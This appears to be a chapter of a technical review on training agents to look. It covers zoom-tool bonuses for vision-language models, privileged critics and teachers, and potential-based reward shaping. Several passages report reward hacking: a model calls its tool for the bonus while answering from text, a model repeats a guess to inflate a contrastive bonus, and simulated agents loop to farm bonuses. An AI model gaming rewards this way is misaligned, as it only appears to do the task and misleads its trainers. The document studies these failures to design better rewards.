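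The same rule would keep the dark-room robot flicking the switch while it learns. Suppose each flick earns a bonus of $5 \times (0.3 - f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of episodes in which the robot flicks the switch, and no bonus once $f$ reaches 0.3. At $f = 0.1$, the bonus is 1 point, which cancels a beginner's average loss. The robot therefore keeps flicking in about a tenth of its episodes, and $u$ keeps rising, however slowly the robot learns. At $u = 5/9$, $f$ reaches 0.3 and the robot no longer needs the bonus.

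The next table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part. V\* tests small details in high-resolution images, TallyQA tests counting, MVBench tests video, and InfographicVQA tests charts and posters. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Model | V\* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
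| Warm start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Without the warm start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Without examples of self-correction | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

The bonus added 2.5 points on average. The model trained without it went back to reasoning in text alone but still gained about 4 points over the original. Much of the improvement therefore came from further training on this type of question, with or without zooming.

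Removing the examples of self-correction did more damage than removing the bonus. The model trained without these examples used the visual operations more and more, but many of them failed, and it ignored the error messages or continued as if it had received a picture. It earned the bonus by calling the tool and the reward for correctness by answering from text.

### When the accuracy reward is enough

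*VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the same base model, training data and bonus settings. The model trained for accuracy alone scored 78.8% on V\*, and the one trained with the bonus and the penalty scored 82.7%. Without the bonus, the model again stopped zooming, this time within a few training steps. The untrained model scores 70.4%, so the model that stopped zooming still made about two thirds of the other model's improvement.

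But an agent sometimes looks less because it no longer needs to, like a robot that remembers where the blue block is. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries, with a tool that ran each query and returned the result. They rewarded only accuracy. The model soon used the tool less because it had learned to predict the results of most simple queries, and it still matched a specialised system.

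In a web-search task, by contrast, tool use rose sharply. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the search results being too varied to memorise. But the search model also received a bonus of 0.1 for calling its tool, and the query model did not, so we can't tell from the two runs how much of the difference came from the task.

Other models continue to zoom without a bonus. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, describe two, Mini-o3 and DeepEyes v2, that received no reward for tool use during reinforcement learning but had first learned from extensive demonstrations. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) also uses a 0-or-1 reward for the outcome. To encourage tool use, it draws its training data mainly from two earlier zooming projects.

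An experiment by Helm and Gurevych helps to explain why some models keep zooming and others stop. They took several models that had learned to zoom with the help of a bonus, removed the bonus, and trained them further for accuracy alone on hard visual questions. The models kept zooming, and their scores with the tool rose by one or two points. They also continued training Pixel Reasoner's warm-started model, which had been trained on demonstrations but never with a reward. It used the tool in 60% to 90% of its answers for the first third of training, after which its tool use fell almost to zero.

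This fits the dark-room calculation, in which a robot that enters the accuracy-only phase with $u$ above 5/9 keeps using the switch, and one that enters below it may stop. On this reading, practice with a bonus had taken the first group past the threshold, but Pixel Reasoner's demonstrations had not done the same for its model. Mini-o3's demonstrations apparently had, though no experiment has isolated what made them better. Hard questions may also help, since a model that can't answer without zooming has less incentive to stop, but they were not enough for the warm-started model.

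None of these runs shows a model learning to zoom from the accuracy reward without earlier help. Mini-o3 had first been trained on demonstrations, and the models that Helm and Gurevych trained further had already been trained with a bonus.

### Rewarding a well-chosen look

A bonus for every zoom rewards useless crops as much as useful ones. If the trainers know which region matters, they can reward the model for finding it. *Zooming into Comics* (2025) does this by scoring how much each crop overlaps the target region and whether the model zoomed the expected number of times. But someone has to mark the target regions first, and in many tasks nobody knows in advance where an agent should look.

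An earlier method for robots avoids such labels. In 2023 Shang and Ryoo, in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, trained agents that control their own view as well as their movements. A separate network receives two successive views and guesses which movement the agent made between them. The agent's reward for looking is

$$-(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the true movement. If the robot's arm is out of view, the network can't tell what the arm did, and the agent gets a penalty close to 1. A view that makes the movement obvious brings the penalty close to 0. Shang and Ryoo report that a simple positive reward did not guide the agent well.

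The researchers tested the method, SUGARL, on five simulated tasks for a robot arm with a movable camera. In the door-opening task, the best version of SUGARL scored 291. An agent with a single policy for both arm and camera scored 23, and an agent using the best manually set camera view scored 241. In the block-lifting task, however, an agent using a camera fixed to the robot's hand scored 234, and no version of SUGARL scored above 110. The single-policy agent also had a different architecture from SUGARL, so the large gap between them in the door-opening task doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

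SUGARL needs a careful balance between its two rewards. Shang and Ryoo multiply the penalty by the average task reward per step, which they take from agents that can see everything or from the highest possible score. They also found that the part of the agent that controls the view usually needs the task reward as well as the penalty in order to learn. One reason may be that the penalty concerns the agent's own movements. In the dark room, if the lamp lit the robot's arm and left both blocks grey, the robot would avoid the penalty entirely.

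The method that Helm and Gurevych published in September 2026 measures whether the crop made a difference to what the model wrote next. If the model zooms and answers correctly, the training program treats its crop as a good one. It then picks a different region of the same image and calculates how probable the model's own words would have been after seeing that region instead. For each *token*, a word or part of a word, the score is

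$$\log \frac{2p}{p + p'}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability after the real crop and $p'$ its probability after the substitute. If the crop made no difference, the score is 0. If the token would have been impossible after the substitute, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The program limits extreme scores, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. A tenth of that is the bonus, and a wrong answer earns none.

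At first the substitute region doesn't overlap the real crop. After 30% of training it begins to overlap, and the overlap grows to 17.5% of the area the two regions cover together. The model therefore has to choose its crops more and more precisely to earn the same bonus. This gradual increase in difficulty is the *curriculum* in the paper's title.

Without it, the model found a shortcut. When asked for the colour of a man's backpack, it guessed "black" from the blurred full image, then zoomed into about a fifth of the picture and repeated its guess. Repeating the word made its text more probable after the real crop, so the bonus rose even though the model had learned nothing from the crop. Helm and Gurevych never saw this model change its first answer after zooming. The model trained with the full curriculum zoomed into less than 1% of the same image and correctly answered "blue".

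Helm and Gurevych compared their reward with two simpler bonuses on three base models, without demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. "Then accuracy only" refers to the further training without a bonus, which they did not complete for Gemma.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-VL | Then accuracy only | InternVL3.5 | Then accuracy only | Gemma 4 |
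|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, no zoom tool | 72.6 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner's bonus for rare zooming | 74.3 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Fixed bonus for zooming and answering correctly | 74.8 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| Contrastive curriculum | 75.4 | 77.1 | 67.0 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

The contrastive reward scored highest on Qwen2.5-VL and, after further training, on InternVL3.5, though by less than a point each time. On Gemma it scored lowest of the three bonuses. The top row is more striking, because training Qwen2.5-VL to answer without zooming raised its score by 15 points from the 57.6 it scored without the tool before training. Helm and Gurevych calculate that this gain accounts for about 80% of the improvement that earlier work achieved with zooming.

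(Pixel Reasoner's bonus also worked here without a warm start, although Su and colleagues had found the warm start essential. Helm and Gurevych had the model give its crops in absolute pixel coordinates, which may have made the tool easier to learn.)

To measure looking directly, Helm and Gurevych built a test from pictures of muffins and chihuahuas, which are easy to confuse at a distance. The pictures form a numbered grid, and the model has to say which of the two is in a given cell. Because the cell's position is known, they could measure how much of the cell each model's last crop covered. Pixel Reasoner's crop covered 14% on average. A model they trained with the same bonus covered 49%, the model with the fixed bonus for correct answers covered 90%, and the contrastive model covered 87%.

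Most of the improvement in aim therefore came from making the bonus depend on a correct answer, and the elaborate comparison of crops added little. Zooming into too large an area did less harm than missing the target. Across the models, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the share of the target that the crop covered (0.93) than with the share of the crop that the target filled (0.43).

If the bonus requires a correct answer, a model that never answers correctly after zooming never receives it. Helm and Gurevych note that their method, like the fixed bonus, therefore needs training questions easy enough for the model to sometimes succeed while it is still bad at zooming.

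### Looking when there is no need

The muffin test includes one-cell grids, where a single muffin or chihuahua fills the image. Zooming is pointless on these, and the instructions tell the model to decide whether zooming would help. On the largest of these images, the contrastive model after its further training zoomed 99 times out of 100, and the model with Pixel Reasoner's bonus zoomed every time. Most of the crops showed the cell number printed in the corner. The contrastive model got 72% of these largest images right, and the model with the bonus got 81%. Over all the one-cell images, the contrastive model scored 79% without the zoom tool and 74% with it.

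Helm and Gurevych describe this as a learned reflex. Their bonus encourages it, because a correct answer is worth 1 point without zooming and up to 1.1 with it, so the model gains by zooming even if this lowers its accuracy by as much as 9%. But the model trained with Pixel Reasoner's bonus had the same habit, although that bonus stops once the zoom rate reaches 30%, and both models had since trained for accuracy alone. The accuracy reward has no penalty for zooming like the point the dark-room robot loses for flicking the switch, so a zoom that does no harm in training leaves the score unchanged. An extra look with no penalty could not hurt an ideal decision maker, but it hurt these models because they gave too much weight to what they had just seen.

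The obvious correction is to penalise each look, but this can undo the training. When Helm and Gurevych added a small constant penalty for using the tool, their model stopped using it entirely. In *Look Where It Matters*, the model learned from demonstrations before it was penalised for its crops. *AdaptVision* (2025) accounts for how often the model calls the tool, penalises oversized crops and rewards useful ones. A penalty may be safer once the model has learned to use what it sees, just as the dark-room robot accepts the −1 only after training.

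The size of a bonus also affects the score, sometimes unpredictably. When Helm and Gurevych raised the final overlap in their curriculum from 17.5% to 20%, the average score with the tool fell from 75.4 to 65.5, and when they lowered it to 15%, the score fell to 73.3. A fixed bonus of 0.01 gave 74.8, 0.03 gave 71.8, 0.3 gave 73.9 and 1 gave 73.6. These scores follow no clear pattern and vary by 3 points, about three times the gap between the best and worst of the three bonuses on the same model.

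## Training with information the finished agent will not have

Instead of offering a beginner a bonus for looking, trainers can help it by using information during training that the finished agent won't have, such as the position of the blue block. Researchers call this *privileged information*, and DREAM's identifying number was an example. It is easy to misuse, because an agent that is given the block's position doesn't need the light, and a robot that learns from that agent may never learn to look.

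### Planning as if the agent could already see

The QMDP shortcut makes this mistake in planning. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as a simple way to find approximate policies for POMDPs. It first solves the much easier problem of an agent that always sees the true state, then averages that agent's values over the real agent's belief:

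$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{\text{MDP}}(s')\right]$$

Here $V_{\text{MDP}}(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ to the all-seeing agent. In the dark room, that agent presses the blue block at once, whether the light is on or off, so $V_{\text{MDP}}$ is 10 wherever the blue block is. A step later, those 10 points count as 9. As in the earlier calculation, waiting therefore scores 9, using the switch scores 8 after its penalty, and pressing a block at even odds scores 0, so the robot waits forever.

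The score of 8 for the switch happens to be correct, because the robot can see after flicking it. The 9 for waiting is too high, because waiting is worth only 7.2 even if the robot turns on the light immediately afterwards. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's values are an upper bound on the true ones, so any error is an overestimate.

A hint about the blocks doesn't help much. The QMDP robot presses the left block only when $20p - 10$ exceeds 9, so its belief $p$ that blue is on the left must be above 0.95. When $p$ is between 0.9 and 0.95, the robot still waits, even though pressing is the best action.

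Even so, *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* reports near-optimal policies from several simple methods on extremely small problems. The tiger problem shows how QMDP can succeed by accident. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the tiger's position on the next step whatever it does, so it gives listening no credit for the information it provides and only compares the −1 for listening with the expected reward for opening a door. Opening a door is better once the agent is more than 90% sure, so a QMDP agent listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. This is also the best policy for the repeated game. Likewise, if each wait in the dark room gave a reward of −2, QMDP would score waiting at 7 and the robot would turn on the light.

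### A teacher that sees too much

The same mistake can occur in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy a teacher's actions. Suppose the teacher can see the colours in the dark, so it presses the blue block at once and never touches the switch. It presses left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, but the robot sees two grey blocks every time, so it learns to guess.

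Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the pupil's the *imitation gap*. They prove that a pupil that learns to match the teacher as closely as possible ends up with an average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the pupil:

$$\pi_{\text{pupil}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

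where $o$ is what the pupil observes. For two grey blocks, the average is ½ for pressing left, ½ for pressing right and 0 for the switch. QMDP averages the all-seeing agent's scores, whereas imitation averages its choices. One robot waits for ever and the other guesses, and both average 0.

One example from Weihs and colleagues is a corridor with a goal at one end. The pupil starts in the middle and sees only nearby cells. It should walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there, but the teacher knows where the goal is and always walks straight to it. The pupil learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are ten cells away and the pupil sees one cell ahead, this random walk takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for the sensible search.

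Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with teachers that could see different distances, training each combination of teacher and pupil 25 times. A pupil did almost as well as possible when its teacher saw exactly as far as it did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, though the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results. A teacher that sees only as far as its pupil has to search, so the pupil can learn to search by copying it.

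Some robot projects collect demonstrations that include looking. For *ActiveArena* (2026), researchers recorded 640 successful trajectories on eight real-world tasks to fine-tune robot policies. The tasks require abilities such as turning the head or torso to find an object, or moving whatever hides it. But good demonstrations of this kind are hard to get. Hu and colleagues say people find it unnatural to operate a robot while looking through its wrist camera. They also say the demonstrator limits how well some methods perform, including *Vision in Action* (2025), which learns from human demonstrations.

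Reinforcement learning after imitation may not correct what the pupil has learned. In the four-door version of *Poisoned Doors*, another example from Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must discover. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, in an order that changes every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A pupil that copies the teacher picks one of those three doors at random and averages −0.67. To do better, it would have to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. The dark-room pupil has a similar problem. It has learned never to touch the switch, so it won't find out what the switch is worth.

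The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, decides state by state whether to copy the teacher or learn from reward. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,L_{\text{copy}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\right], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

$L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how badly the pupil matches the teacher, and $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning objective. To find the weight $w$, ADVISOR trains an extra policy that gets the same observations as the pupil but learns only by copying the teacher. The distance $d(s)$ measures how far this policy's choice is from the teacher's, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If this policy can't match the teacher, the teacher is probably using information that the pupil lacks.

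In the dark, the copier gives the teacher's choice a probability of only ½, so $d$ is $\log 2$ under the distance measure that Weihs and colleagues use. If $\alpha$ is 4, copying gets a weight of 1/16. In the light, the copier can match the teacher exactly, so copying gets a weight of 1. The robot therefore learns from the teacher to press blue in a lit room. This soon makes the switch worth using, and the robot learns to use it from the reward.

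Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible score for an agent that doesn't know which door is good. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation alone scored −0.59, and the best ordinary mixture of the two scored −0.17. In two variants of a task where the agent crosses a grid with rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.77 and 0.80, and no other kind of method scored above 0.04.

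Some of these tasks were designed to expose the imitation gap. The gap also seems to matter in simulated homes, where the agent had to find an object of a given type. Imitation alone succeeded in 13.6% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning alone. ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning alone, succeeding in 22.7% of attempts after a tenth of the training compared with 11.1%, but it finished slightly behind at 29.9%. Most of the 13 tasks involve navigation, where a program can easily compute the teacher's shortest path.

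### A critic with extra sensors

Many reinforcement learning methods train two parts together. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how good the actor's actions are. The finished agent needs only the actor, so the critic can use sensors that the robot won't have later. Hu and colleagues do this in a method called *asymmetric advantage weighted regression*, or AAWR, which chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

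$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,z)\sim d_\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu(a\mid z)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,z,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a \mid z)\right]$$

- $s$ is the true state, for which the extra sensors' readings can stand in, and $z$ is the robot's own summary of what it has seen and done.
- $\mu$ is the policy that produced the training data, and $d_\mu$ describes how often each combination of $s$ and $z$ occurs under it.
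- $A^\mu(s,z,a)$ is the *advantage* of action $a$, which means its value minus the average value of what $\mu$ does in that situation. The critic estimates it from both $s$ and $z$.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage counts. The larger it is, the more equally the method treats good and bad actions.
- $\log \pi(a \mid z)$ rises as the new policy becomes more likely to take action $a$. The new policy depends only on $z$.

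The exponential factor makes the robot copy actions that turned out well more strongly than actions that turned out badly. Without it, the robot would simply imitate the data.

A critic that is given the colours still gives a high score to turning on the light, because it evaluates a policy that can't see them in the dark. Suppose the policy always presses blue in a lit room, but in the dark it guesses three times out of four and flicks the switch otherwise. The critic scores the flick at 8, because the policy will then see the colours. Guesses average zero, so the policy's average from the dark is a quarter of 8, or 2, and the flick has an advantage of 8 − 2 = 6. Waiting leaves the policy in the dark, so the critic scores waiting at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, whereas QMDP scored it at 9.

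Even with this critic, looking and acting still depend on each other. If the policy pressed at random with the light on, the critic would correctly score the flick at −1.

The objective comes from the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected advantage among those that use only $z$ and stay close to $\mu$. Theorem 1 of the paper states that when a penalty replaces the limit on distance from $\mu$, solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the formula above. The proof first finds the best improved policy for an agent that can also see $s$, and then finds the policy based on $z$ that is closest to it.

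Those two steps do not always solve the original problem, because copying an all-seeing policy brings back some of the imitation gap. A direct solution would average the advantages over the hidden states before taking the exponential. In the dark room, a blind press would then count as 0 and a flick as 8, so the flick would win at any $\beta$. AAWR takes the exponential first, which gives a lucky press more weight than an unlucky one takes away. Apart from a common factor, the two weights are

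$$\text{flick: } e^{8/\beta}, \qquad \text{blind press: } \tfrac12\left(e^{10/\beta} + e^{-10/\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta = 10$ they are 2.2 and 1.5, and the robot learns to use the switch. At $\beta = 2$ they are 55 and 74, and it learns to guess. The change comes at about $\beta = 2.9$. The theorem is therefore better read as supporting an approximation, which is good when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward.

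Hu and colleagues also prove that the version without extra sensors generally has a different solution, because it averages before taking the exponential. In the dark room, that solution would be better if the critic's estimates were correct. The more serious problem is that a critic without extra sensors can settle on wrong values.

Suppose the lamp takes one step to warm up, and the robot doesn't remember flicking the switch. After the flick, it still sees grey. A critic with only the robot's view scores the flick at −1 plus the discounted value of an ordinary grey room. The light comes on during the next wait, so waiting gets the credit. This critic will rate waiting above flicking however much data it has. A critic with a sensor on the lamp can tell a warming lamp from a cold one, so it values the flick correctly. A robot with a perfect memory would avoid the problem, but real robots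 usually keep only a summary of the past.

### AAWR on simulated and real robots

Hu and colleagues tested AAWR on eight tasks with three types of robot arm: the small Koch, the xArm and the Franka.

| Task | Robot | What the policy receives | What only the critic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a barely visible marble | Simulated Koch | Side camera | True positions |
| Pick up a fully visible block | Simulated xArm | Side camera | True positions |
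| Find and lift a cube | Simulated Koch | Wrist camera with a narrow view | True position of the cube |
| Pick up a sweet blind | Real Koch | Joint positions and where the sweet started | Where the sweet is now |
| Find a toy in cluttered furniture (four tasks) | Real Franka | Wrist camera and a record of past positions and views | The toy's outline and location in the image |

The cube task is the clearest case of an implicit sub-goal. The robot earned 1 point for lifting the cube and nothing for seeing it. Its 100 demonstrations came from a script that had access to the cube's position and went straight there, so they contained no deliberate search to copy. AAWR still learned to scan the area during 900,000 steps of practice, and it then succeeded almost every time.

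A rival method first trained a teacher with full information, then trained a student to copy it. The student's success rate levelled off at 80%. It went to the middle of the area and failed when the cube was in a corner, outside the camera's view. Another method gave the policy limited access to the cube's position during training, with a penalty for using it, but the policy performed poorly once that access ended.

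Extra sensors also helped when the block was fully visible and the agent didn't have to search for it. AAWR again did much better than AWR, the same method without them. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary critic has to learn to find the block in the image, while the privileged critic receives its position directly. Part of AAWR's lead in the other tasks may therefore come from easier learning in general.

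In the blind task, the real Koch arm can sense through its joints whether its gripper has closed on something. After 40 to 50 practice episodes, AAWR picked up the sweet in 89% of trials and AWR in 55%. Plain imitation succeeded in 41%. When the sweet slipped, the AAWR robot often went back and tried again.

In the four search tasks, the robot looked for a toy pineapple or duck hidden on shelves or in a cabinet. An object detector checked the wrist camera's image for the toy every five steps. After two detections in a row, the robot handed control to $\pi_0$, a general-purpose policy for robot arms that has no memory and searches poorly by itself.

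Here the reward made seeing the toy an explicit goal, so the robot had to learn only how to search for it. The robot earned a small amount for a large, well-placed view of the toy and 10 points when the toy overlapped a chosen region of the image. It learned to search entirely from demonstrations by human operators.

The first number in the table is a search score, with a third for spotting the toy, two thirds for approaching it and full marks for keeping it in view. The second number is the percentage of trials in which $\pi_0$ then grasped it.

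| Method | Shelves, pineapple | Shelves, duck | Shelves and cabinet | All furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 92 / 44 | 81 / 44 | 78 / 40 | 73 / 50 |
| AWR | 80 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 52 / 10 | 33 / 40 |
| Imitation | 30 / 20 | 48 / 17 | 28 / 15 | 32 / 15 |
| $\pi_0$ alone | 11 / 17 | 67 / 33 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 20 |
| $\pi_0$ with instructions from Gemini 2.5 | 31 / 28 | 33 / 17 | 28 / 15 | 15 / 10 |
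| Fixed search of every hiding place | 64 / 44 | 96 / 22 | 53 / 45 | 78 / 30 |

AAWR beat AWR and imitation on both measures in every task. The fixed search beat AAWR on three of the eight scores, although Hu and colleagues say that AAWR outperformed the baselines in all metrics. But the fixed search took three to seven times as many steps, so AAWR's main benefit over a hand-written routine was speed. AAWR's grasping results have standard errors of 11 to 17 points, so its lead of 50 to 40 over AWR in the last column could easily be chance.

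The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. The results in the last column used 50 demonstrations by one expert. With 195 demonstrations of mixed quality from four people, AAWR's search score in that task fell from 73 to 55 and its grasping rate from 50% to 20%, no better than $\pi_0$ alone. The robots rarely searched the left side of the scene, although some of the demonstrations covered it.

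Hu and colleagues chose the extra sensors by hand and suggest that a future method might select the useful information automatically. They also propose training the generalist policy to search, instead of switching between two policies. It is still unknown whether AAWR works on longer tasks, where the robot must gather information several times.

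## Whether the objective should mention the light

Training bonuses and privileged critics are removed before the finished robot starts work. A designer could instead make turning on the light a permanent part of the objective, so that the robot always earns points for it as well as for pressing the blue block. Collecting the points for the light may then become the robot's aim. But if the robot earns points only for pressing the block, it may stop turning on the light before it has learned to use what the light shows.

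### A bonus that replaces the task

Suppose the robot gets 5 extra points every time the light comes on. Turning the light on now earns 5 − 1 = 4, and turning it off still earns −1. A robot that flicks the switch for ever collects

$$4 - 0.9 + 0.9^2 \times 4 - 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{4 - 0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 16.3$$

Turning on the light and then pressing the blue block is worth 4 + 9 = 13, because the press ends the episode and the agent can collect no more bonuses. The best policy is therefore to keep flicking the switch forever and ignore the blocks. Under the original task reward, that policy is worth −10, as bad as pressing the red block immediately.

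With a bonus of 4, finishing the task wins by 12 to 11.1. The two policies are equal at a bonus of about 4.2.

A bonus that is safe for a trained robot can still stop a beginner from learning. A beginner presses blocks at random even with the light on, so a press earns it 0 on average. With a bonus of 4, it earns 3 by flicking the switch once and then pressing a block, but 11.1 by flicking the switch forever. It will therefore stop pressing blocks, and then it can't learn which one to press. Pressing a block becomes the better choice only once the robot picks the blue one about 95% of the time. For a beginner to use the switch and keep pressing blocks, the bonus has to be between 1 and about 2.1.

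The designer would need to know the task's numbers well to keep the bonus in that range, which also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, even a perfectly trained robot would flick the switch forever once the bonus exceeds about 2.2.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

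### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that can't create such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves. Suppose a lit room has a potential of 5, and a dark room and the end of the episode both have a potential of 0.

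| What the robot does | Task reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the light on | −1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = +4.5 |
| Turns the light off | −1 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Waits in the light | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Presses a block in the light | +10 or −10 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Waits or presses a block in the dark | As before | 0 |

Turning the light on earns an extra reward of 4.5. Turning it off one step later earns −5, which the discount factor reduces to −4.5, so the extra reward for the cycle is zero. The robot can't gain by staying in the light either, because it loses 0.5 at each step, and these discounted losses eventually add up to 4.5. If it turns on the light and then presses the blue block, its total is −1 + 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 8, the same as without the extra reward.

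Klassen sets out the general proof, which starts from the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the old value of every action in state $s$ gives values that satisfy the Bellman equation for the new reward, so these are the new action values. Since every action in a state loses the same amount, the best action does not change.

The guarantee has conditions, and one of them matters in the dark room because the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards along an episode of $N$ steps. All the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves

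$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original total and $U_\Phi$ the new one. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ may depend on its actions, so it has to be zero. Grześ gives an example in which one ending earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. At any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent prefers the worthless ending.

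The lamp in the dark room stays on after the robot presses a block, so a designer could easily make the mistake of keeping the potential at 5 when an episode ends in the light. Turning on the light and then pressing a block would then earn an extra 0.81 × 5, or about 4 points. Suppose both blocks give a reward of 10, so the robot doesn't need to see. Pressing one immediately would still be worth 10, but turning on the light first would be worth about 12 instead of 8.

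Klassen adds that when rewards aren't discounted, every policy must eventually reach an end state, which must again have a potential of zero. The cancellation works along any sequence of states, so it doesn't matter that the robot sees only part of its world. The training program, however, must be able to check whether the lamp is on.

According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward keeps the same best policies in every environment. Other bonuses can be safe in a particular environment, as the bonus of 4 is for a trained robot in this room. But if turning the light off carried no penalty, the same bonus would make switching it on and off for ever worth 15.8, compared with 12 for finishing the task.

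Shaping is safe because the shaping rewards cancel over a complete episode, but this also limits how much they can help. Each episode earns the same total as it would without shaping, so an agent early in training that turns on the light and presses at random still averages −1. If the agent learns only from episode totals, shaping gives it no extra incentive to use the switch.

Shaping can help learners such as Q-learning, which correct one estimate using another. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a learner makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. In the dark room, the second learner would start with an estimate of 5 for a lit room. It would then value turning on the light at −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and the robot would keep doing so until bad presses had lowered the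 estimate. That gives the robot some practice in the light, though not necessarily enough.

The most helpful potential is the true value of each state, which is 8 for the dark room and 10 for the lit one. Turning on the light then earns 0, waiting in the dark earns −0.8, and pressing a block in the dark earns −8 on average. In the light, pressing blue earns 0 and pressing red earns −20. A robot could play perfectly by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, but the designer would have to solve the task first to know these values.

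A rough estimate of progress is easier to provide than an exact one. In one test that Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the estimate, called the potential, rises by the same amount with each flag. Designers can reward sub-goals this way without making them worth pursuing for their own sake, provided that the agent loses the points it earned for progress when it undoes that progress or finishes.

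### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much damage a designer does by rewarding a means as if it were an end. Its example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number $M$, respectively.

The agent can choose to move or to stay. If it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with only a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. At the instrumental goal, it can stay indefinitely or move straight to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

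Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always moves averages 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 because it leads to something valuable. Staying there earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, so the agent will stay at the instrumental goal forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible in this example.

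The definition of *conflation* covers any reward function that mixes reward with value in this way. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the *relative value* of each state, meaning how far the future rewards from that state exceed the long-run average under the best policy. A substitute reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't affect the agent's preferences between policies in this setting. The number $\beta$ is the *degree* of conflation. At 1, the substitute consists entirely of value.

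With $M$ at 100 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a degree of conflation slightly over 0.02 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. Theorem 1 generalises this for the three-state example. If the degree of conflation is always at least some fixed positive amount, then for a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, every policy that maximises the substitute reward has an average true reward of −1.

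Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make slight conflation dangerous:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

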